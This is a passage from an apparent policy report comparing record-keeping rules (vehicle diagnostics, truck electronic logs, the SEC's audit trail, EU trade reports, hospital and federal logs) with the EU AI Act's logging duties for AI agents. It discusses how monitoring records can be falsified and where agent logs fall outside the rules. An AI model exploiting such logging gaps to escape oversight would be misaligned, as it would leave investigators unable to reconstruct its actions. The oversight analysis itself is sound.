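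It is difficult to say how much OBD-II reduced air pollution, because engines and fuels also improved. The system has also failed badly at least once. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and lower their emissions during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, yet the cars passed their inspections for years. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by fitting their own instruments to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The format was sound, but Volkswagen wrote the diagnostic software itself and had excess emissions to hide.

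The benefit to independent garages was clearer. Federal law required carmakers to share the information needed for emissions repairs, and anyone could buy a cheap reader that worked on every make. But carmakers kept their own codes and tools for many other systems, and newer cars send data to them wirelessly without using the socket. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 to give owners and garages access to that data, and carmakers spent years fighting it in court.

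### Electronic logs in trucks

US truck drivers may generally drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working window. They used to record their hours on paper, and false entries were so common that people called the logs "comic books". In *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, required most of these drivers to use electronic logging devices (ELDs) from December 2017. An ELD connects to the engine, so it can record that the truck is moving regardless of what the driver enters.

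The Code of Federal Regulations' *ELD data automatically recorded* lists eight items: the date, time, location, engine hours, vehicle miles, and the identities of the driver, vehicle and carrier. Manufacturers can store these in any kind of database, but when an official asks for the log, the ELD must produce a single comma-separated text file in a layout that FMCSA specifies. The Department of Transportation provides a system that receives this file and analyses it for inspectors. One program can therefore check logs from hundreds of ELD models at the roadside, and the government did not have to specify how the devices work internally.

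According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, which covers the department's report to Congress, FMCSA originally estimated that a device would cost $419 a year with a mobile connection or $166 without one, and would save $809 per driver on paperwork. The department said that actual costs had been in line with its estimates and that officials now spend less time on each log.

The mandate's main purpose was to prevent crashes caused by tired drivers, and its results on this are disappointing. The government had predicted 1,844 fewer crashes and 26 fewer deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared changes at smaller carriers with changes at a control group of eight large carriers, which the mandate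 hardly affected because they had installed ELDs years earlier.

The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate. But their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

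The researchers give the raw figures in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators before the mandate, 8.0% in its first months and 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. Over the same part of each year, unsafe driving violations in this group rose from 248 a week in 2017 to 356 in 2018. This increase of about 43% is larger than the published study's 26% because it is a simple before-and-after comparison. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and fell among large carriers by a small amount that could be due to chance.

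This is probably because many drivers are paid by the mile. Drivers who could no longer hide an extra hour at the wheel to finish a delivery could recover some of the lost income by driving faster, which criminologists call offence displacement.

The finding on compliance is strong because the drop came in two steps that match the two stages of enforcement. The evidence that crashes rose is weaker. Eight large companies are an imperfect comparison for thousands of owner-operators, and freight demand was high in 2018. The researchers controlled for shipment volumes and new registrations, but small carriers may have taken on more of the extra work than these figures captured. They also had less than nine months of data after the mandate. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an analyst who found a "very dramatic" fall in speeding violations across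 the whole industry around the start of strict enforcement. He did not dispute the crash findings, and both results may be right, because an industry-wide fall in speeding could hide a rise among the smallest carriers.

The government has no better evidence on whether electronic logging devices improved safety. According to FreightWaves, the share of inspections that found a violation of the daily or weekly hours limits fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.77% four years later. But the Department of Transportation told Congress that it could not isolate the devices' effect on safety, because new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database were introduced over the same period. FMCSA would probably know more if it had first introduced the devices in only some states or groups of carriers.

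### Devices that falsified the logs

FMCSA let manufacturers certify their own ELDs. It published test procedures, but these were not binding, and a manufacturer only had to describe how it had tested the device (FMCSA, 2017). Self-certification got many products onto the market quickly, but it also let in some that helped carriers cheat.

*FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegations that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time and insert rest periods while the truck was on the road. The agency also alleges that others uploaded false logs during an inspection, and that some logs showed trucks moving at up to 130 mph, which made the driving time look shorter. These logs could still satisfy the file format. The specification gives each record a check value, but the formula is public, so a dishonest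 provider can alter an entry and calculate a new value to match.

FMCSA has responded mainly by removing devices from its list. FreightWaves' *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors* (2026) reports that the agency revoked 38 in 2025, over 80% more than in 2024. In December 2025 it began to check providers' contact details, technical specifications and pictures of the device before listing a product, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA overhauls ELD vetting for truck drivers* (2025). On 12 November 2026 it removed 133 devices at once, including 12 that providers had withdrawn themselves. The burden of these removals falls largely on carriers, who have 60 days to replace a revoked device. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) warns that inspectors may take drivers off the road after that.

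The American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, now wants independent certification like Canada's. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) cites an analysis in which fleets caught tampering with ELDs had a 56% higher crash rate. This suggests that inspectors should examine such fleets closely, though it doesn't show that tampering causes crashes, since a company that falsifies logs probably neglects safety in other ways too. FMCSA's head said in October that changes to ELD oversight were in preparation (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *FMCSA’s Barrs*).

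### How far the comparison with agents holds

A fixed list of fields helped most when investigators repeatedly faced the same question and could answer it with sensor data. Airspeed and rudder position also mean much the same thing in every aircraft. Agents have few fields like that. For example, "success" had one meaning in A's harness and another at the bank, so a legislator who made it a required field would still have to define it.

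Fixed formats were useful in garages and at the roadside, where people with no connection to the manufacturer had to read data from any make of vehicle within minutes. Crash laboratories managed without a fixed format because they had time and documentation. An inquiry into a single serious agent incident seems more like crash laboratory work, while automatic checks on several hundred firms seem more like roadside inspection. For those checks, standardizing only the exported file, as was done for electronic logging devices (ELDs), seems better than prescribing how each product stores its data.

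The truck mandate disappointed for two separate reasons. Accurate records did change drivers' working hours, but tiredness was only one cause of crashes, and drivers could take other risks instead. Some records were also false, because carriers choose and pay for the devices that monitor them. A deployer is in a similar position when it picks the harness that logs its agent. Testing products before sale could help with the second problem but not the first.

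The comparison is weakest on the speed of change. An airline can use one set of decoding documents for a whole group of aircraft for years. If a harness changes every week, a year of logs may span fifty versions, so each log would need a version label and somebody would have to keep a description of every version. However, adding a field to a harness requires no new hardware. NHTSA's sixteen years partly reflect the pace of car production, so agent vendors could comply with a new list far sooner, but a list that took sixteen years to write would be out of date by the time it was published.

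Agents also have no single responsible manufacturer comparable to Boeing or Ford. A regulator can hold a carmaker responsible for all the data from a car's diagnostic socket, but a rule for agent manufacturers would have to specify which of the four companies in the double payment it covered. Certifying A's harness would not have put a shared identifier into the bank's log. After a collision, police find both cars at the scene and can read both recorders, whereas an accountant at A starts with one log and has to find out who holds the others.

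## Records required of financial firms, hospitals and government agencies

US stock-market regulators have had the same difficulty as A's accountant, but with thousands of firms instead of four. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, mostly within minutes, and recovered much of the loss that afternoon. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and its counterpart for futures markets took nearly five months to publish a full account of this "flash crash", partly because the orders had passed through many exchanges and brokers, each with its own records.

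### One audit trail for US stocks and options

The SEC had plenty of data in 2010, according to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Since the late 1980s, brokers had answered its questions in a universal electronic format called the electronic blue sheet, but blue sheets list only completed trades. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq stocks and for options, which came out of legal settlements in 1996 and 2000, also covered orders. Joining these sources was slow and prone to error because some had no "key fields" in common, the same problem as with A's log and the bank's.

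In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single database of orders in US stocks and options, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The database is meant to let regulators follow any order from the moment a customer places it until it trades or is canceled.

The CAT links records by what its plan calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a customer orders 500 shares through a small broker, which reports the order under its own number, S-12. The small broker routes the order to a larger one with the identifier R-80 and reports that identifier too. The larger broker records the order as L-55 and reports that it arrived as R-80. The same process repeats when the larger broker routes the order to an exchange. The central database matches the routing identifiers to link S-12 and L-55 as the same order, and gives the whole chain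 a single identifier. Each firm only has to report the routing identifiers it sends and receives, so it can keep its own numbering and doesn't need to know the whole chain.

A and the bank could have linked their records the same way, using A's `tool_use_id`. The events involving C are harder to link. An order at one broker normally comes from an order at another, but A's second payment had several possible causes, and somebody would have to decide which counts as its parent.

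Both the sender and the receiver report each handover, so the receiver's report can be used to check the sender's. Trading firms such as Citadel want to drop some of this double reporting to save money, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether reports from only one side would be less accurate.

### Twelve years to completion

The exchanges did not get a plan approved until November 2016. Their first contractor for the database missed its deadlines, and in 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA. By 2020 the SEC had evidently lost patience. That May, according to its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), it set four target dates and ruled that exchanges could recover less of their costs from brokers if they missed them. Brokers started reporting in June 2020. By September 2021 the data were good enough for FINRA to retire the old Nasdaq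 trail, and the exchanges declared the CAT complete in July 2024.

The consolidated audit trail, which US regulators ordered after the flash crash of May 2010, was still unfinished on 24 August 2015. Prices fell so fast at the opening that day that exchanges halted trading in individual securities more than 1,200 times, and regulators had to study this second episode with the older data sources.

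### Why the CAT cost so much

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Volume explains much of the difference. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The 2016 estimate works out to about $3.80 per million records at the planned volume, and the 2025 budget to about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume. The comparison is rough, since the two counts may not use the same unit, but it suggests that the cost per record was lower than planned even though the total budget was over four times the estimate.

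Options accounted for much of the growth. Software that quotes prices for options updates them constantly, and the median number of quotes a day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025. The people who wrote the rule did not choose this growth. An authority that collected every tool call by every agent would face the same risk, because the number of calls would depend on how people build and use agents.

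The SEC has since cut the budget considerably while keeping the core data. In December 2024 it relaxed requirements for processing and storing options quotes, and let the operator move raw data older than 15 days to cheaper storage. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) covers a second order, from September 2025, which gave the operator more time to link records and loosened the rules on reprocessing late records. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) summarises a third order, from March 2026, which allows deletion of data older than three years, adds a spending cap and ends several reporting requirements.

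Most of these savings come from linking the same records later, making them slower to search or keeping them for less time. The original plan seems to have required more speed and storage than investigators needed, although the SEC may instead have accepted slower investigations to save money.

These budgets cover only the central database. Brokers and exchanges also pay for their own reporting systems, and in 2016 the SEC estimated the total cost to the industry at well over a billion dollars a year.

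### Who pays and who decides

The legal fights over the CAT have mostly been about money. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs it, and brokers, who pay much of its cost, have none. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes and can impose costs on everybody else.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 order on funding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC had not explained why it let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers, and had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court did not object to the formula for dividing the fees. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar formula that bars exchanges from passing on their share directly and ends fees for brokers after March 2028. The American Securities Association, the trade group that won the first case, challenged the new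 order within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to order the CAT at all.

Privacy was the other main complaint. The plan had required brokers to send customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC waived the Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020, and the names of American customers in February 2025. It made these changes permanent in January 2026. The CAT still assigns each customer a code, so an investigator can follow one person's orders across several brokers but has to ask a broker for the person's name.

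On 20 November 2026, after more than a decade of argument over the CAT, the SEC proposed to take it over. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the SEC would repeal Rule 613, collect substantially the same information directly from exchanges and brokers, and pay for the system with money from Congress. Randall puts the saving at more than $100 million a year but does not give the baseline. *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) lists 29 exchanges and associations that would lose their role in running the CAT, and reports that the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

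### What regulators have done with the CAT

The clearest gain from the CAT is that it includes cancelled orders, which blue sheets leave out. Some cases depend on these orders, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand.

The SEC also credits the CAT with exposing an alleged front-running scheme. It accused a man named Billimek of telling an associate, Williams, about large trades that Billimek's employer was about to make. Williams allegedly traded first and closed his positions once the price had moved, and the scheme brought in more than $47 million. SEC staff found the pattern by comparing the timing of the two sets of trades, which requires data from more than one firm. They also used the CAT in their 2021 report on GameStop to show that the number of accounts trading the stock rose from under 10,000 to nearly 900,000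 within a month.

These are good examples, but the agency that chose them has an interest in defending the system, and we can't tell from them how many cases would have failed without it. Surprisingly, fourteen years after the rule, the SEC's first questions to the public in its concept release are which regulatory uses require the CAT and whether other sources would be enough.

### Transaction reports in the EU

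The EU collects less data. Since 3 January 2018, investment firms have had to report each completed trade in most financial instruments to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. The reports omit orders that did not trade, so there is no chain of order events to link. Reporting started a year later than planned because the authorities' own computer systems were not ready.

Each report has 65 fields, and every firm submits it in the same XML format, based on ISO 20022, an international standard for financial messages. A firm must report the price, quantity, buyer and seller, and identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the one that executed it. The firm gives each algorithm its own code and must use that code consistently. The code is the closest thing in these rules to an agent identifier. The difficulty is that the firm has to decide when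 a modified algorithm has become a new one.

Someone also has to supply the values for a required field. The EU rules identify companies by a 20-character code, the Legal Entity Identifier, which a company has to obtain from an issuer. Two weeks before the rules took effect, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) accepted that many clients still had no code, and gave firms six months to get codes for them.

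How accurate a firm's clock must be depends on the kind of trading. It may differ from Coordinated Universal Time, the world standard, by at most one second for trades agreed by voice, one millisecond for most electronic trading and 100 microseconds for high-frequency trading. The new US proposal is looser for brokers. Legis1 sets a limit of 50 milliseconds for most clocks and one second for those used only for manual orders, the same limits brokers already have under the CAT's plan.

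Under a 50-millisecond limit on clock error, one broker's clock can be 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow. An order that takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the first broker to the second can seem to arrive 90 milliseconds before it left. The CAT can still join the two records by matching their identifiers. It needs accurate clocks to put orders from unrelated firms in sequence, for example to see who traded first. If firms shared an identifier for each agent's tool call, ordinary clocks would probably be enough for most investigations.

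### Wrong reports in the right format

Reports in a uniform format have often been wrong. In March 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), then applying EU law, fined UBS £27.6 million for errors affecting about 136 million transaction reports and Goldman Sachs £34.3 million for errors affecting about 220 million. The errors at both banks went on for more than nine years, all before the 65-field report was introduced. Errors have continued under the new format. In October 2025, under the UK's version of the 2018 rules, the FCA fined Sigma Broking, a London firm, about £1.1 million for inaccurate reports on some 925,000 trades over five years.

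An automatic check can reject a report with no price or a code of the wrong length, but it will accept a valid code for the wrong client. If a firm sets up its software incorrectly, every report will contain the same mistake. Fines for such mistakes at least show that regulators compare the reports with other evidence.

Derivatives offer a more direct test of shared identifiers. Since 2014, EU law has required both parties to a derivative to report it under the same trade identifier, so that databases can pair the two reports. ESMA found in 2021 that about 20 million open derivatives, nearly half of the total, were unpaired. Some parties had reported late or not at all, and others had failed to agree on an identifier. In April 2024 the EU introduced a new report with 203 fields in a single XML format. It also set a deadline for the party that creates the identifier to pass it on, since the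 earlier rule had not ensured that both parties would have it in time.

### Hospital logs

American hospitals have a much lighter duty. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires them to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that hold electronic health data. The government issued the rule in February 2003, and most organisations had to comply by April 2005. The rule does not specify which fields to record or what format to use. A separate programme that certifies health-record software is more specific and refers to a published standard for the contents of an audit log.

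ISO 27789, an international standard for the audit trails of electronic health records, requires each entry to identify at least the user, the patient, what the user did and when. These four items show who has looked at a patient's record, which is what patients most often ask, but they don't show why. The bank could supply the equivalent four items for both of A's payments without showing why there were two.

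Misuse is hard to find because it depends on the reason for an access. A nurse may properly open dozens of records in a shift, and an improper access produces an entry that looks like the others. In *Using statistical and machine learning to help institutions detect suspicious access to electronic health records*, Boxwala, Kim and colleagues (2011) tried to distinguish improper accesses from proper ones. They combined two months of access logs with other data held by the organisation and calculated 26 features of each access. Privacy officers labelled 1,291 accesses as suspicious or appropriate, and the researchers trained two statistical models on the labels.

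They then tested the models on 58 accesses that the hospital had separately investigated and found improper. The models flagged 76% and 79% of them, while a simpler baseline flagged none. So the logs contained useful evidence, but extracting it took other data and a fairly elaborate analysis. The hospital had also already caught these 58 cases, and snooping that nobody had noticed may look different.

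Warning employees who are caught opening records improperly seems to deter them from doing it again. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large medical centre that used software to find 444 such employees. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them, and 2% of those warned did it again, compared with 40% of the others. Culbertson ran a company that sells such software, and the trial covered one institution, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily.

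A log has no such effect if nobody reads it. Someone used the login of a former employee of a doctor's office to enter the systems of Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, every day for a year from April 2011. The intrusions exposed about 80,000 patients' records. The group paid $5.5 million in a 2017 settlement. The government said it had failed to review its records of system activity regularly, even though it had identified the risk itself.

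### M-21-31 and federal networks

In 2020 Russian hackers used a tampered update to SolarWinds software to get into nine federal agencies, and gaps in the agencies' logs made it hard to tell what the hackers had done. The White House budget office responded in August 2021 with memorandum M-21-31, which specified the events agencies should log and the minimum data for each. It also told agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage.

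The memorandum rated agencies at four levels, from EL0 to EL3:

| Level | Name | Deadline | Some of what it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | None | The agency has not fully met the most critical requirements |
| EL1 | Basic | August 2022 | The most critical logs, consistent timestamps and access for federal investigators |
| EL2 | Intermediate | February 2023 | More kinds of log, and a published description of their structure |
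| EL3 | Advanced | August 2023 | All required logs, monitoring of user behaviour and automated responses |

The EL2 item on log structure falls between requiring a common format and requiring none. Each agency could keep its own structure if it documented that structure for others, much as airlines document how to decode their flight recorders.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies at the final deadline. The Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had reached EL3, another three agencies were at EL1, and the remaining 17 were at EL0. The scale somewhat overstates the shortfall, because an agency that had met nearly all of the most critical requirements was still rated EL0, or "not effective".

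Agencies told GAO that they lacked staff, had technical trouble with logging and got too little information from others about threats, none of which concerned formats. They were competing with private companies for security specialists. Any extra money for the logging that the memorandum required had to come from Congress.

In December 2023 GAO made 20 recommendations to 19 agencies, mostly to finish the work. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, has helped mainly with guidance. It advised agencies on which logs to collect first, and in January 2025 published a playbook for using the additional logs that Microsoft had made available to them.

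The best evidence that such logs matter comes from the State Department. In June 2023 its staff noticed odd entries in an email access log that cloud customers then had to pay extra for. The entries came from a Chinese espionage operation that had reached mailboxes at 22 organisations. The department had written its own alert for this kind of entry, so the discovery depended as much on its analysts as on the log.

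### Time, cost and use compared

| | CAT | EU transaction reports | US hospital logs | M-21-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule fixes | Fields, format, linkage, clocks and a central database | Fields, format and clocks | A duty to record and examine | Events, minimum data and retention |
| From rule to usable data | 8 years to the first broker reports, 12 to completion | Under 4 years | About 2 years to the legal deadline | 3 of 23 agencies fully compliant after 2 years |
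| Cost | About $156 million in 2026 for the database alone | Spread over firms and national regulators | Spread over hospitals | Spread over agencies |
| Documented use by supervisors | Spoofing, front-running and the GameStop report | Searches for market abuse, and fines for bad reports | Penalties after breaches | Audits of compliance |

The table cannot isolate the effect of setting a standard format, because the four rules require such different things. The EU also had a head start, as its firms had been reporting trades under an earlier law since 2007. Still, the EU set 65 fields and a message format in a third of the time the US took to finish the CAT, so it is hard to blame the CAT's delays on standardisation itself. Linking every order across every firm was a far larger job than the EU's, and the SEC gave it to a committee of competing exchanges that had little reason to hurry.

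The costs in the table are hard to compare because the CAT has a single published budget, while nobody adds up what thousands of hospitals spend on their logs. Having a single figure also makes the CAT's cost easy to criticise. The lighter rules probably cost each organisation less, but the table doesn't prove it.

Supervisors used the records most where they could search them without asking anyone first. The SEC could look for front-running across the whole market before it suspected anybody, whereas the health regulator normally sees a hospital's log after a breach or a complaint. This advantage of central collection may be worth $156 million a year for trading, because market abuse often shows up only when someone compares several firms' orders. To justify central collection for agents, an authority would first need to name a harm that it could find only in the combined records of many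 firms. The double payment does not qualify, because A's accountant found it in A's own books and needs only C's and the bank's records of the same invoice.

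## What AI laws require to be logged

The EU's AI Act probably has the most detailed logging rules of any AI law, but they would not have required any of the four firms to log the double payment. The rules cover only "high-risk" systems, and paying a company's invoices is not a high-risk use. For high-risk systems, the Act requires events to be logged and sets a minimum retention period, but it leaves nearly everything else to standards that are still unfinished.

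### Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or has changed so much that its original assessment no longer holds. The other two are helping the provider monitor the product after sale and helping the deployer monitor the system in use. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the article, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

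Each provider must work out which events and fields these purposes require. One vendor of a hiring agent might log every tool call with its arguments, while another logs only the final ranking and any errors. Both could argue that their logs let an employer monitor the agent.

The EU AI Act lists required log fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as a police system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. If the system wrongly matches a passer-by, an investigator can look up the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. But the list omits the software version and the watchlist entry that the system returned, and it sets no field names or encoding. Legislators could list these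 fields because investigators ask similar questions after every wrong match, as they do after every plane crash, whereas no such questions apply to both a hiring agent and a grid-control system.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another EU or national law provides otherwise. Financial firms keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so an authority may still have the instructions for reading a log long after the log has been deleted.

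Both articles apply only to logs under the firm's control. If a vendor runs a hiring agent on its own servers, the employer may have no logs to keep. A separate company that hosts the model, like B, is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so its records fall outside both articles. Article 25(4) deals with this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have written contracts with its suppliers of models, tools and services, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI, may recommend model terms for these contracts. Those terms could include a clause about passing on a shared call identifier, though the Act doesn't mention one.

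The words "technically allow" in Article 12 leave another gap. Several coding agents come with telemetry turned off, and a vendor could argue that a high-risk agent complies if the deployer can turn it on. A stricter reading is probably better, because deployers must monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs, a requirement that makes little sense if there are no logs. No court can settle this until the logging duty applies. Legislators who borrow from Article 12 could avoid the problem by requiring logging to be on.

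Article 21 of the EU AI Act lets authorities access a provider's logs if they give reasons. The Act gives no such right to other firms, such as one trying to find out why it made the same payment twice.

The claim that Article 12 requires logging capabilities to conform to "recognised standards or common specifications" is out of date. That requirement was in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the adopted law. A provider can therefore follow a harmonised standard and be presumed to comply, or use another method and explain it in its quality management documents. Even the 2021 wording would not have set a format, since it didn't name a standard.

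### Dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules days before they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to its recitals, compliance was more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Annex III systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

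The exemption for older systems could cover agents that change often, because routine updates to a harness may not count as substantial. A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could be updated every week for years and never need to meet Article 12.

### What the two logging standards contain

Two draft standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970, the international one, covers the logging of AI systems in general. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18229-1, which builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one links it to the articles of the Act, a link that can create a presumption of compliance.

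In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a mere possibility. The difference matters in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. It groups the triggers, meaning the events that cause the system to write an entry, into three categories:

| Category | Triggers |
|---|---|
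| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs the system was not designed for, and drift in the model's behaviour |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits |

The list suits a system that classifies images or scores applications better than an agent that takes actions. It has no separate trigger for logging a tool call or a handover to another agent. The draft requires providers to log events related to inputs and outputs. A tool call is an output of the model, so a careful provider would log it, but a less careful one could treat the finished task as the output and log only that.

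The draft then divides the information in each entry into required and recommended items. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German association of electrical engineers, lists both as mandatory. The items include error codes and messages, the operation that failed, retry attempts, fallbacks, recovery steps, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers.

A's accountant could have learned from a record of retry attempts whether the harness had re-sent the first payment automatically. But VDE's summary mentions no identifier that A and the bank would share. The draft requires traceability between log entries only where it is technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk.

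VDE also concludes, correctly, that the draft imposes no "fixed schema". An entry can be a JSON object, a written note or a screenshot. The draft lists what an entry "can include": a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. It only recommends the timestamp and the standard date format. Annex A provides an information model with a sample data structure, but the annex is "informative", so nobody has to follow it. The draft's closest wording to "fixed schema" is "does not assume a fixed structure", which describes the logging component (the software that writes the log) rather than the records.

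This draft is even looser than CEE, which critics faulted for letting products choose between JSON and XML. Two hiring agents could both conform to the draft, yet an inspector would need a separate converter for each one's logs. The provider's technical documentation must still specify the log's data structures, explain how the provider chose which events to log, and justify the accuracy of any timestamps. Airlines have a similar duty for flight recorders.

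The drafters left so much open because, as they argue in their introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". That is a good argument against a long compulsory list, but a weaker one against requiring the few items every investigator needs, such as the time and the software version.

CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from its logs to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without some kind of version label could hardly meet this definition. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so the bank's missing reply would qualify.

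Both checks concern a single system. A's agent could have been the version A approved, done what A intended, and still paid the invoice twice. Its log would then pass the test without helping anyone tell whether A, B, C or the bank was responsible. The loss also would not count as harm under the draft, which includes property damage only where it can lead to injury or interference with fundamental rights.

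The European draft may require logs to be kept for well over six months. The provider has to choose a level of traceability by answering questions about the dangerous situations it has identified. If the possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. It is hard to say how this would apply to a candidate who never learns why an agent rejected them.

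### Where the standards stand in December 2026

Neither logging standard provides a presumption of compliance yet. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025. They missed both deadlines and by October 2026 had published one standard, on quality management.

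CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The logging standard will almost certainly miss that target. It went out for public comment only on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027.

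ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June that the international standard had reached the final-draft stage, though Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list by Luxembourg's government, still showed both logging standards as under development in July. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry by the German standards institute, already refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that ISO has published the international text or is about to. The same entry still lists the European edition as a final draft, and only a European standard can become a harmonised one.

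After publication, the European Commission reviews each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to its *General FAQ*. If CEN publishes the logging standard on schedule, the review and the providers' own preparations will have to fit into about six months. If the standards fail to arrive, the Commission could write its own "common specifications", which could contain a list of fields.

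There is also some dispute about how openly the standards are made. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to make the process more transparent. This matters for logging because the committees writing the standards, whose drafts must be bought, are deciding most of what an inspector will find in a log.

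The EU postponed Article 12's duty to keep a log along with the other requirements, although that duty didn't depend on the standards. American hospitals have had to record activity in their systems for two decades under a rule that doesn't specify which fields to record. The EU could similarly have let Article 12 apply in 2026 and added the details later. Providers would have had to guess what an authority would accept, which was the burden the amendment was meant to relieve, but investigators would have had some records to work with.

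### Which agents the duty reaches

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

A hiring agent that reads applications, ranks the candidates and invites the best ones to interview is high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The vendor must build in the logging and explain to the employer how to collect, store and interpret the logs. The vendor and the employer must each keep the logs they control. An agent that only arranges interview times may be exempt as a system that performs a narrow procedural task, but the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

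A **coding agent** is usually outside the rules, even if it can delete a company's database, because Annex III doesn't list writing software as a use. Infrastructure cases are harder. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, for example. The 2026 amendment narrowed "safety component" to exclude systems intended solely for user assistance or automation, but the term still includes systems whose failure would endanger people. An agent that writes a draft for an engineer at a power company to review is probably exempt, but one that changes the grid's protective software on its own may not be.

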